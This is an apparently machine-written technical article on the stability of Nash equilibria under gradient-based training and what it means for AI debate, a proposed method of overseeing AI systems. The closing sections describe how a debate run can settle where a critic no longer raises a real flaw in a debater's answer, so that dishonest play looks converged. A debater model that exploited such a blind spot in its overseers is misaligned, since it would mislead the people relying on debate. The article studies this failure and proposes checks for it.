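# Local stability of Nash equilibria under gradient-based training, and honest play in debate games

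## Debate games, equilibria and the test for stability

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human overseers cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who is a human or a model standing in for one, and the winner gets the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic version. Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice may propose Alaska and Bob Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare every possible destination. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly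 what the other loses.

The method rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best way to win should be to give the correct answer and argue for it truthfully. A Nash equilibrium is roughly a pair of strategies that neither player has reason to abandon. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They also hoped that some form of gradient descent would find such an equilibrium and that training would be stable around it. Without that stability, honest debaters might forget how to answer dishonest ones.

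These hopes can fail separately. The judge and the rules determine whether an honest equilibrium exists and whether dishonest ones exist beside it, and a mathematician can study that without training anything. Even if an honest equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion piece, Amodei and Irving conceded that self-play had worked well for Go and other games but that they had no theoretical guarantee it would do so for debate. Training that does reach the honest equilibrium may not stay there after a noisy batch of verdicts or a lucky bad argument disturbs it, and the mathematics of stability bears on whether it stays. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) made similar distinctions in listing what a developer would have to show: that the system makes few mistakes at equilibrium,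 that training has come close to an equilibrium, and that the error rate will not drift upwards during deployment, while training continues.

### Kinds of equilibrium

One debater has parameters x and the other has parameters y. In a language model, x and y are each lists of billions of numbers, but the definitions are the same for single numbers. Each player tries to minimize a loss, f(x, y) for the first and g(x, y) for the second. A debater's loss is its expected reward with the sign reversed, and in a zero-sum game g = −f. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can lower its own loss by changing its own parameters while the other's stay fixed. If this holds only for small changes, the equilibrium is local. It is strict if every such change raises the loss of the player who makes it.

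Gradient-based training uses only the slopes at the current point, so it is convenient to define equilibrium in terms of derivatives. In *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014) defined a differential Nash equilibrium as a point where each player's cost has zero slope and strictly positive curvature in that player's own parameters, with the other player's parameters held fixed. They proved that such a point is always a strict local Nash equilibrium. The converse is false, since the cost x⁴ has a strict minimum at zero but zero curvature there.

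Exceptions like x⁴ are rare because they must satisfy more equations than there are unknowns. A game with m parameters has m slopes, and setting them all to zero gives m equations in m unknowns, whose solutions are typically isolated points. For a curvature to vanish at one of these points, an additional equation has to hold by coincidence, and a slight change to the costs is enough to break it. For example, subtracting a tiny multiple of x² from x⁴ turns the flat minimum into a local maximum between two ordinary minima.

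Results of this kind for games in general don't automatically cover zero-sum games such as debate. Zero-sum games require g = −f, so they make up a vanishingly small fraction of all games, and all the exceptions to a general result could be among them. Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020) proved in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All'* that, for a generic smooth cost function, every local Nash equilibrium of the corresponding zero-sum game is a differential one.

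It would arguably be a mistake to rely too heavily on the word "generic" in any such theorem, because real debaters' cost functions are not arbitrary smooth functions.

Many settings of a neural network's parameters produce identical behaviour, so the cost is exactly flat along some directions, whatever the judge does. Mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, are another exception, because a player's expected cost is linear in its own probabilities and so has no curvature.

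An equilibrium with positive curvature can still disappear after a small change to the game. Ratliff and colleagues give the example of two people in adjoining rooms who choose heating levels x and y, at costs x²/2 − xy and y²/2 − xy. Each does best by matching the other, so every point on the line x = y is a differential Nash equilibrium. Adding εx to the first cost, for any nonzero ε, however small, removes all of these equilibria, because both slopes are zero only if x − y + ε = 0 and y − x = 0, which cannot both hold.

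The game is fragile because its equilibria are degenerate, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives introduced below has determinant zero. Ratliff and colleagues proved that a differential Nash equilibrium is structurally stable when this determinant is not zero. Any sufficiently small smooth change to the cost functions then leaves exactly one equilibrium nearby, which is also a differential Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar and Ratliff showed that every differential Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game is structurally stable in this sense.

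In debate, a small change to the costs might come from a slight bias in the judge. A structurally stable honest equilibrium survives the bias but moves by an amount that depends on how close the game is to being degenerate. Weakening the coupling in the first person's cost from xy to 0.9xy leaves the heating game with a single equilibrium, at zero. Adding εx to that cost then shifts the equilibrium to x = y = −10ε, ten times the disturbance. A small fault in the judge could therefore make an equilibrium noticeably less honest without destroying it.

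Debate theorists also use other kinds of equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first and a follower plays its best response. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relies on training methods that converge to such equilibria. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does best whatever the opponent does. The paper adds that training for dominant strategies is much more stable in practice.

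### Gradient play and the game Jacobian

In gradient play each player repeatedly steps down the slope of its own cost and treats the other as fixed. With step size η, the new parameters are

x_new = x − η ∂f/∂x  and  y_new = y − η ∂g/∂y,

with both slopes taken at the old point. As the steps shrink towards zero, the path approaches the solution of a differential equation:

dx/dt = −∂f/∂x  and  dy/dt = −∂g/∂y.

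Real training uses noisy estimates of the gradients. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) showed in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that several common methods work this way, including multi-agent policy-gradient reinforcement learning.

A point where both slopes are zero is a rest point, and every local Nash equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space is one. What happens after a small push depends on how the slopes change nearby. The game Jacobian collects those changes:

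| | As x changes | As y changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of f in x | ∂²f/∂x² | ∂²f/∂x∂y |
| Slope of g in y | ∂²g/∂y∂x | ∂²g/∂y² |

The diagonal entries are the curvatures of each player's loss in that player's own parameter. The other two measure how much a move by one player changes the slope of the other's loss. When each player has many parameters, every entry becomes a block of numbers. Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* that local Nash optimality concerns only the diagonal blocks, whereas stability depends on the whole matrix. A local Nash equilibrium can therefore be unstable.

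Near a rest point where the game Jacobian is J, a small displacement δ follows dδ/dt = −Jδ to first order. The component of δ along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ changes over time as e^(−λt). A positive real part of λ therefore means attraction to the rest point, a negative real part means repulsion, and a nonzero imaginary part means rotation.

For f = x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 and g = −f, the slopes are x + 2y for the first player and y − 2x for the second. The rows of J are therefore (1, 2) and (−2, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1 ± 2i. Training spirals into the origin, with any displacement shrinking as e^(−t) while it turns through two radians per unit of time. The shrinkage comes from the players' own curvature and the rotation from the coupling between them.

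In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) made a related division for any game, splitting J into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric remainder. The squared distance from the rest point changes at the rate −2δᵀSδ, so at any instant the antisymmetric part changes only the direction of the displacement δ.

### The stability test

In continuous time, a rest point is stable if every eigenvalue of J has positive real part, and nearby strategies then approach it exponentially fast. It is unstable if any eigenvalue has negative real part. If some real parts are negative and the others positive, the point is a saddle of the dynamics. It attracts strategies along some directions and repels them along others, and training from a random start almost never ends there. These signs assume that players minimise losses. Much of the literature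 on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data, uses the opposite sign, so that negative real parts mean stability.

With a finite step size η, each update multiplies the displacement by I − ηJ, where I is the identity matrix. The test becomes |1 − ηλ| < 1 for every eigenvalue λ of J. If all the eigenvalues have positive real parts, this holds when η is below 2 Re(λ)/|λ|² for every λ. In the example above, η must be below 0.4.

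Strong rotation severely limits the step size. Raising the coupling in the example from 2 to 10 changes the eigenvalues to 1 ± 10i. The largest permissible step falls to just under 0.02, and even the best step needs about 140 updates to halve the distance to equilibrium. With no coupling, a single step of size 1 reaches the equilibrium exactly. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) identifies eigenvalues with large imaginary parts as one of the main reasons GAN training fails to converge. Debate training has met a similar constraint in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI judge supplies the feedback, the learning rate for debate was a quarter of that in the comparison runs, "for multi-player stability", and debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy.

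When a real part is zero and none is negative, the continuous-time test is inconclusive. Consider a single player with cost x⁴, −x⁴ or a constant. The slope and curvature at zero are zero in all three cases, so the test cannot distinguish them, but the player converges to zero in the first, moves away from zero in the second and stays where it is in the third. Convergence in the first case is slow, with each tenfold reduction in distance taking about a hundred times as long as the one before. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) lists the same range of outcomes when all real parts are zero. With finite steps, the equilibrium is unstable if any λ is purely imaginary and not zero, because |1 − ηλ| then exceeds 1 at every step size η.

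Unequal learning rates also change the calculation, because each player's rate multiplies its own rows of J. Outside zero-sum games, this can make a stable equilibrium unstable or an unstable one stable (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020, *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*).

The test also offers some support for dominant strategies. If honesty is dominant for the first debater, the slope of f in x is zero at the honest x for every y, so the entry ∂²f/∂x∂y is also zero there. The eigenvalues are then the players' own curvatures, with no rotation. This argument requires smooth costs and strictly positive curvature. A guarantee that the honest debater wins does not ensure positive curvature, since some other strategy might win just as often.

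Stability is local, so gradient-based training may reach a stable equilibrium from only a small region of starting points. Mahesh and colleagues ran gradient play on a smooth version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare. Both outcomes were stable differential Nash equilibria, and both hunters did better with the stag. Of 81 starting points, 36 led to the stag and 45 to the hare. Similarly, an honest equilibrium in a debate game could be stable and preferable, but most training runs could still miss it.

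### Why a game can go round in circles

Ordinary training uses gradient descent on a single loss. Each small enough step lowers the loss, so training cannot return to an earlier point. The loss's matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so all its eigenvalues are real. In a game, each player's update changes the other player's loss, and the combined updates generally do not follow the gradient of any single function. Potential games are the exception, because all the players' gradients come from one shared function.

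The simplest cycle comes from f = xy and g = −xy, a one-parameter version of an example in Balduzzi and colleagues. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, though not a strict one. The slopes are y and −x, the eigenvalues are ±i, and x² + y² never changes in continuous time, so the players circle the equilibrium forever. Finite steps push them outwards, and with a step size of 0.1 they are about 64 per cent farther from it after 100 updates. More complicated games can produce chaos, and Mazumdar and colleagues note that the Lorenz system, a standard example, can arise from gradient play among three players.

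Without a common loss, there is also no obvious way to measure progress. Two debaters can hold a steady win rate against each other while both are still changing their strategies. The experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore included matches between each debater and opponents from slightly earlier and later in training.

Mazumdar and colleagues ask whether all equilibria of the game are attracting under the players' learning rule, and whether all attracting points are equilibria. If some equilibria repel, a proof that honest play is an equilibrium does not show that training will remain there. If some attracting points are not equilibria, debaters may settle where one of them could still gain by changing its strategy, and a proof that every equilibrium is honest does not apply to their behaviour there.

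## A two-parameter game in which stable points need not be equilibria

One parameter per player is enough to separate the points that attract training from the equilibria of the game. Let

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy + (c/2)y²,

where a, b and c are fixed numbers, the x-player minimises f and the y-player maximises it. In a debate, x could be the strategy of a debater who answers the question, y the strategy of a critic, and f the critic's expected reward. The y-player's cost is −f, so the two slopes are ax + by and −bx − cy. Both are zero at the origin, which is therefore a rest point whatever the three numbers are. The game Jacobian has rows (a, b) and (−b, −c).

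Both eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix have positive real parts exactly when their sum and product are positive. Here the sum is a − c and the product is b² − ac, so the origin attracts nearby strategies if a > c and b² > ac. The players' own curvatures are a and −c, so the origin is a differential Nash equilibrium if a > 0 and c < 0. Those signs imply a > c and b² > ac, so every such equilibrium is stable. But a game can also meet the two stability conditions when a and c have the same sign, and then the origin attracts nearby strategies without being an equilibrium.

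### Why true equilibria attract

With a = 1, b = 2 and c = −1, the game is the spiralling example from the previous section, whose equilibrium is stable for step sizes below 0.4. The players converge fastest at a step size of 0.2, where each update shrinks their distance to the equilibrium by about 11 per cent. At 0.4 they circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

Every differential Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is stable in the same way, however many parameters the players have. Let A and C be the matrices of second derivatives of f in the x-player's and y-player's parameters, respectively, and let B be the matrix of mixed derivatives. The game Jacobian then has block rows (A, B) and (−Bᵀ, −C). Its symmetric part S, the average of the Jacobian and its transpose, has diagonal blocks A and −C and zeros elsewhere, because the mixed derivatives cancel.

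As before, the squared length of a small displacement δ changes at the rate −2δᵀSδ. If δ has components u for the x-player and w for the y-player, this rate is

−2(uᵀAu − wᵀCw).

At a differential Nash equilibrium, A and −C are the players' own curvatures, and both are positive definite. The rate is therefore negative for every nonzero displacement, so nearby strategies converge to the equilibrium from every direction. If s is the smallest curvature of either player, the displacement shrinks at least as fast as e^(−st), and every eigenvalue has a real part of at least s. The coupling B can't make the equilibrium unstable, however strong it is.

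*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) gives a similar proof, using an inequality of Ky Fan's that bounds the real parts of a matrix's eigenvalues by the eigenvalues of its symmetric part. Mazumdar and colleagues proved the result at about the same time. Mazumdar and Ratliff showed that in almost all zero-sum games, every local Nash equilibrium is a differential one, so the theorem covers all the local equilibria of those games.

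This result does not cover equilibria with flat directions, which are common in neural networks. *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria* (Vater, Foglia and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that allows zero curvature as long as the game Jacobian is invertible, but it concludes only that, to first order, the distance from the equilibrium never grows. No stronger conclusion is possible under that assumption, because f = xy satisfies it and its players circle forever.

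### An attracting point at a worst response

Now let a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1. The eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.32i, so training converges to the origin for any step size below 0.5. But if x stays at 0, the y-player's reward is y²/2, which makes y = 0 its worst response. The y-player would gain by moving in either direction, so the origin is not an equilibrium.

The y-player stays at the origin because the x-player moves too. Suppose a disturbance pushes y to 1 while x is still 0. At first the y-player gains by increasing y further, so y climbs to about 1.18. Meanwhile the x-player reduces x because y is positive, and once x falls below −y/2, the y-player does better by reducing y. Both parameters then spiral back to the origin.

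If the x-player always played its best response, x = −y, the y-player's reward would be −y²/2, which is largest at y = 0. The origin is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium with the y-player as leader, because a leader that anticipated this response would choose y = 0. Under gradient play, however, the y-player doesn't account for this response, and with x fixed at 0 it could still increase its reward by changing y.

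Mazumdar and colleagues showed that the same thing happens whenever a > c > 0 and b² > ac, a condition that a continuum of games satisfies. Small changes to the costs therefore do not remove the false equilibrium, just as they do not remove a structurally stable true one.

In *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) describe the difference geometrically. Almost every local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a saddle of f at which f curves upwards along the minimiser's axis and downwards along the maximiser's. When a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, the origin is also a saddle, but f rises along both axes and falls only along diagonals such as x = −y, which neither player can move along alone. They conclude that any saddle of f not aligned with the players' axes in this way could be a stable point that isn't an equilibrium, and that such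 points could be very common.

Checking for rotation doesn't reliably identify stable points that aren't equilibria, either. Daskalakis and Panageas give the example f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, in which the x-player is at its worst response at the origin. The eigenvalues there are 0.2 and 0.55, both real, so the players approach the origin without spiralling.

They also built a two-parameter polynomial game with several rest points and ran gradient play from 10,000 random starts. About 78 per cent of runs reached the game's one local Nash equilibrium, 19 per cent reached a stable point that was not an equilibrium, and 3 per cent did not converge. Because they designed the game to contain a stable point of this kind, the percentages are little guide to how often training would reach one in other games. The results do show that such a point can have a large region of attraction.

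### When one player learns faster

Suppose the y-player learns k times as fast as the x-player. This multiplies the second row of the game Jacobian by k. The sum of the eigenvalues becomes a − kc and their product becomes k(b² − ac), so k can change the sign of the sum but not of the product.

With a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, the sum is 2 − k, so the origin becomes unstable when the y-player learns more than twice as fast as the x-player. At that speed, y moves away from the origin before x can adjust.

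With a = −1, b = 2 and c = −2, the eigenvalues at equal learning rates are again 0.5 ± 1.32i, and the origin again attracts without being a Nash equilibrium. This time the x-player is at its worst response, since its cost is −x²/2 when y = 0. The sum of the eigenvalues is 2k − 1, so the origin remains stable however much faster the y-player learns, and loses stability only if the y-player learns less than half as fast as the x-player.

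The y-player's best reply is y = x. If the y-player always makes that reply, the x-player's cost is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The origin is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium with the x-player leading, and a fast-learning y-player behaves much like the follower.

| a, b, c | Eigenvalues at equal rates | Player with an unused improvement | Origin attracts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, −1 | 1 ± 2i | Neither | k > 0 |
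| 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | y | k < 2 |
| −1, 2, −2 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | x | k > 0.5 |
| −2, 2, −1 | −0.5 ± 1.32i | x | k > 2 |

The game in the last row also has a Stackelberg equilibrium with the x-player leading. This equilibrium repels when both players learn at the same rate, and attracts only if the y-player learns more than twice as fast as the x-player. The game is a simplified version of an example in Fiez and Ratliff (2020), *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*.

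Another example amounts to playing the games in the two middle rows side by side, with two parameters per player. The origin of the combined game is attracting when k is between 0.5 and 2, which includes equal learning rates. Each player could do better by changing one of its parameters, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. It is not a Stackelberg equilibrium either, whichever player leads. They also constructed a more complicated game in which a point of this kind coexists with two differential Nash equilibria, and training at equal rates could end at any of the three.

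By contrast, Fiez and Ratliff prove that a differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable at every learning-rate ratio k, a result they credit to earlier work. The proof above also shows this if we measure the squared distance as |u|² + |w|²/k instead of |u|² + |w|². The cross terms still cancel and leave the same negative rate.

The zero-sum assumption matters here. Chasnov and colleagues found that when each player has one parameter, a stable Nash equilibrium of any two-player game stays stable at every ratio, but that this is not always true when players have more parameters. They also proved that with one parameter each, any stable point that isn't a Nash equilibrium becomes unstable at some ratio.

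The required ratio can be very large. In the games above where a and c have the same sign and b² > ac, the threshold is k = a/c. If a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0.01, the y-player has to learn more than 200 times as fast as the x-player before it leaves its worst response. With c this small, the y-player's gain from moving grows slowly near the origin, so the pull away is weak, but the gain may still be large if the y-player can move far enough.

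### Local minimax points

In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argued that local Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for many machine-learning games, because one player in effect moves first and the other responds. They proposed a local version of Stackelberg equilibrium instead. A point (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if, for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x\* and y\*,

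f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max f(x, y′),

where the maximum covers all y′ within a distance h(δ) of y\*. The function h can be any that shrinks to zero along with δ. The left-hand inequality means that the y-player can't improve by a small move. The right-hand one means that the x-player can't improve by a small move once the y-player is allowed a small reply, which may be larger than the move that provoked it.

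Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point. In the quadratic game, the origin is a local minimax point if c < 0 and a − b²/c > 0. The quantity a − b²/c is the curvature that the x-player faces when the y-player always gives its best reply, y = −bx/c. It equals 1 for the game with a = −1, b = 2 and c = −2, which therefore meets the condition. The game with a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1 does not, because c is positive. With more parameters, the condition is that C is negative definite and A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ is positive definite. Fiez and Ratliff call points that meet this condition differential Stackelberg equilibria.

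Some games have local minimax points but no local Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues give the example f = sin(x + y). At any rest point, f curves the same way in x as in y, so one player is always at a worst response. But every point where x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point, because the y-player can respond to any change in x by bringing f back to its maximum of 1.

In their main theorem, Jin and colleagues prove that as k grows without limit, the stable points of gradient play coincide with the local minimax points that pass the curvature test, except possibly for points where the y-player's curvature matrix is degenerate. This is because the eigenvalues associated with the y-player approach k times the eigenvalues of −C, and the rest approach the eigenvalues of A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ. All of them have positive real parts exactly when the point passes the test.

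No single finite ratio gives this result in every game. For any fixed k, Jin and colleagues show that some game has a local minimax point that isn't stable, and another has a stable point that isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium under either order of play. Fiez and Ratliff proved that a finite ratio is enough for any one point. If C and A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ are both invertible, the point is stable for all ratios above some finite threshold if and only if it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. A point that is stable at equal rates but is not such an equilibrium becomes unstable above some finite ratio. They also extended the convergence results to noisy gradients, which matters for reinforcement learning.

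They also show that the exact threshold for a differential Stackelberg equilibrium is the largest positive real eigenvalue of a certain matrix. The number of rows in this matrix is the product of the two players' parameter counts. For two debaters with a billion parameters each, that is 10¹⁸ rows, which is too many to compute the threshold this way. A developer can make one debater learn faster, but can't tell from the theorem whether the ratio of learning rates is high enough.

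Large ratios also slow training. In the game with a = −1, b = 2 and c = −2, the largest step the x-player can take is 0.5 at equal rates but about 0.11 when k = 10 and 0.01 when k = 100.

Exchanging the players' roles in the theorem gives a test for Nash equilibria. If a point stays stable as the y-player becomes very fast, C must be negative definite, and if it stays stable as the x-player becomes very fast, A must be positive definite. A point that stays stable in both cases is a differential Nash equilibrium, provided that none of the matrices involved is singular. In principle, a developer could vary the ratio of the players' speeds in both directions and check whether training moves away from the point.

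Real networks may well violate the assumption about singular matrices. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) reports that gradient algorithms can converge to local minimax points in the non-degenerate case but often fail in the general case.

Gradient play can also fail to settle at a global optimum. Jin and colleagues consider f = 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π. The x-player's best choice as leader is x = 0, where y = π and y = −π are equally good replies. Moving x either way raises the y-player's payoff at one of them. But the x-player's slope is 0.2y, which isn't zero at either reply, so gradient play doesn't rest there. A debater could be in the same position if its best strategy has to guard against two very different attacks but it trains only against the one the critic currently uses.

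### Corrections to gradient play

Other methods change the update itself rather than the learning-rate ratio, mostly to reduce rotation. Optimistic gradient play uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which stops the players from drifting outwards in games like f = xy. Consensus optimisation adds a term that shrinks the players' gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues' symplectic gradient adjustment uses the antisymmetric part of the game Jacobian to turn the update towards the rest point.

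None of these methods distinguishes equilibria from stable points that are not equilibria. For the game with a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, a symplectic adjustment of weight 0.5 changes the eigenvalues from 0.5 ± 1.32i to 1 and 4. The dynamics then converge faster and without spiralling, but the y-player is still at its worst response.

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry proved a similar result for a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.1. With these values, the origin attracts both the symplectic adjustment and consensus optimisation for all positive values of their weights. It also attracts gradient play when the x-player learns much faster than the y-player. If the y-player instead learns more than 10 times as fast as the x-player, gradient play escapes the origin.

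Optimistic updates can add stable points that are not equilibria. Daskalakis and Panageas proved that, for small enough steps, every point that is stable under ordinary gradient play is also stable under optimistic play, and that some points are stable only under optimistic play. In their two-parameter experiment, optimistic play reached the local Nash equilibrium from 35 per cent of starts and stable points that were not equilibria from about 55 per cent. Ordinary play reached the equilibrium from 78 per cent of starts.

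The optimistic method did better in a second experiment with five parameters per player. It reached a planted equilibrium from 87 per cent of starts, against 79 per cent for ordinary play. So the method's effect on the odds of finding an equilibrium depends on the game.

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry designed a method, local symplectic surgery, whose only attracting rest points are differential Nash equilibria. If ω is the vector of both players' slopes and J is the game Jacobian, the idealised update direction is

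−½(ω + JᵀJ⁻¹ω).

Near a rest point ω is approximately Jδ, so the corrected dynamics are approximately −½(J + Jᵀ)δ, or −Sδ. Only the players' own curvatures remain, and these alone determine whether the point is a differential Nash equilibrium. In the game with a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, the corrected dynamics are dx/dt = −2x and dy/dt = y. The y-player now moves away from the origin as if the x-player would not respond. Near a true equilibrium, both players approach it without spiralling, because S is symmetric and therefore has real eigenvalues.

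Inverting J is impractical for a large network, so the method trains an auxiliary vector v, with one entry for every parameter of both players, on a faster schedule to approximate J⁻¹ω. This requires products of the Jacobian with vectors, which standard software can compute without building the matrix. Each update takes more computation than one of gradient play, though of the same order. The method can also be slow to leave a false equilibrium, since it begins by following the ordinary gradients and the correction takes effect only after v converges.

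One test game had four attracting points, three of them local Nash equilibria. Ordinary gradient play converged to all four from different starts, while the corrected dynamics converged only to the three equilibria. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry also trained a small generative adversarial network to reproduce eight clusters of points. From one start, ordinary training collapsed onto part of the data while the corrected dynamics recovered all eight clusters. From another start, both methods succeeded. The collapse doesn't establish that ordinary training had stopped at an attracting point that wasn't a local Nash equilibrium.

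The guarantee applies only near rest points where no eigenvalue has a zero real part. The method can still end up in a cycle elsewhere, and it may diverge if the game has no local Nash equilibrium, as with f = sin(x + y). It also drives training away from Stackelberg equilibria that aren't Nash equilibria, such as the origin when a = −1, b = 2 and c = −2, so it would be a poor choice for a debate protocol whose analysis assumes a leader and a follower.

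More recently, Vater and colleagues sought to reduce the computation needed for the symplectic adjustment. They estimate the mixed second derivatives from how the gradients change between successive updates, so each step needs only first derivatives. On a small neural-network task modelled on CLIP, a system that matches images to captions, their method reached losses comparable to those of the exact adjustment in less computing time.

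The version they compared it with builds the mixed-derivative matrices explicitly, which is an inefficient way to compute the adjustment. Their own method stores dense matrices with (m + n)² entries in total, where m and n are the players' parameter counts. For two debaters with a billion parameters each, that is 4 × 10¹⁸ numbers. Their method is also still a symplectic adjustment, intended to speed up convergence to stable equilibria and not to rule out stable points that aren't equilibria.

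### What a settled debate can hide

The game with a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1 describes a debate in which the debater's answer has a flaw that the critic has stopped mentioning. The critic would win more often by raising the flaw against the debater's current arguments. But whenever the critic starts to raise it, the debater quickly learns a reply that leaves the critic worse off, and the critic's gradient pushes it to stop again.

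Such a run looks finished because the rewards are level, the gradients are close to zero and small disturbances die away. The same is true at an equilibrium, so a flat training curve is no evidence that the critic has run out of good objections. Matches against slightly earlier and later versions of each debater may not help either, because those versions may not have tried the missing objection for long.

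A more direct check is to freeze the debater and keep training the critic. With x fixed at 0, any small displacement in y grows as e^(ct), and the critic's reward grows with it. The check must run longer when c is small, because a hundredfold increase in the displacement takes about 4.6 units of time when c = 1 and about 460 when c = 0.01. Developers would also have to repeat the check with the critic frozen and the debater training, because either player may be able to raise its reward by changing alone.

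In this example, the silent critic stays silent during ordinary training if it learns less than twice as fast as the debater, and starts objecting if it learns more than twice as fast. Advice to update one debater more often is in effect advice about choosing k. A faster critic doesn't guarantee honesty, because training that leaves one false equilibrium may move to another or start to cycle.

A fast critic can also keep training at a point where the debater could do better by changing its strategy alone, as when a = −1, b = 2 and c = −2. The designers may want this. An honest debater might be able to win more often by lying to the current critic, but stay honest because the critic would soon learn to expose the lie. A proof that every Nash equilibrium is honest would not cover this case. The designers would need a proof about Stackelberg equilibria with the debater leading, and a critic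 that learns fast enough for that proof to apply.

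## Games whose equilibrium training leaves

Differential Nash equilibria of zero-sum games are stable because the players' cross terms cancel. Players who share some interests lose this protection. Suppose the x-player minimises f and the y-player minimises g, where

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy  and  g(x, y) = (d/2)y² + cxy.

The game Jacobian has rows (a, b) and (c, d). If a and d are positive, the origin is a differential Nash equilibrium whatever b and c are. The eigenvalues have sum a + d, which is positive, and product ad − bc, so the equilibrium is stable exactly when ad exceeds bc. If bc is larger, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, so the equilibrium is a saddle point of the dynamics.

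This condition comes from the players' best replies. If y moves from 0 to 1, the x-player's best reply is −b/a, and the y-player's best reply to that is bc/(ad). When bc/(ad) is above 1, each player keeps moving further from 0 in the same direction. In a zero-sum game c = −b, so bc/(ad) is never positive and the players can't diverge in this way.

Chasnov and colleagues split the cross terms into a shared part p = (b + c)/2 and an opposed part z = (c − b)/2. Since bc = p² − z², the equilibrium is stable when

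ad + z² > p².

Opposed interests help stability and shared interests hurt it. With one parameter each, changing the learning rates can't rescue an unstable equilibrium.

### An equilibrium that repels

In one example, both players have the same cost, x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2, so a = d = 1 and b = c = 2. When y is 0, the cost is x²/2, so the x-player does best at 0, and likewise for the y-player when x is 0. The origin is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, but the eigenvalues there are 3 and −1. If the players move together from the origin to (t, −t), the cost falls by t², although neither player can lower it by moving alone.

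The players converge to the origin only if they start exactly on the line x = y. From x = 1 and y = 0.99, they come within 0.04 of the equilibrium after about 1.5 units of time, but by 5.3 units they are as far away as when they started. A developer who stopped the run at 1.5 units could easily conclude that it had converged.

### Why training almost never ends at a saddle point

Mazumdar and colleagues proved that the starting points from which gradient play converges to a saddle point have zero total volume. A random start therefore leads to a saddle point with probability zero, even if it is drawn from a tiny ball around that point. The proof assumes smooth costs, a game Jacobian whose size never exceeds some bound L, and step sizes below 1/L, which may differ between players.

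The proof begins with points near the saddle point. By the stable manifold theorem, those that converge to it lie on a smooth surface with one dimension for each attracting direction. At least one direction repels, so the surface has fewer dimensions than the space around it and therefore has no volume, just as a line in the plane has no area.

A run that starts further away can converge only if it lands on this surface after some number of updates. With steps this small, each update is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the starting points that land on the surface after a given number of updates also form a set of zero volume. The union of these sets over all numbers of updates still has zero volume.

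Mazumdar and colleagues extended the theorem to noisy gradient estimates that are unbiased and have bounded variance, provided that the noise pushes in every direction, the parameters stay bounded and the shared step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The noise keeps moving the players off the surface, so even a run that starts exactly at the equilibrium leaves it.

Neither theorem limits how long the players can stay near the saddle point, or determines where they go after leaving it. Mazumdar and colleagues also define these saddle points as having no eigenvalue with zero real part, which excludes the flat directions common in neural networks. This exclusion is probably not a serious gap, since versions of the stable manifold theorem allow flat directions as long as at least one direction repels.

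Games with fully shared interests are a special case of potential games. At an attracting point of a potential game, the players' common function curves upwards in every direction, including the directions each player controls, so the point must be a Nash equilibrium. In zero-sum games, training can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

| Type of game | Does every differential Nash equilibrium attract? | Is every attracting point a Nash equilibrium? |
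|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Yes | No |
| Potential | No | Yes |
| General | No | No |

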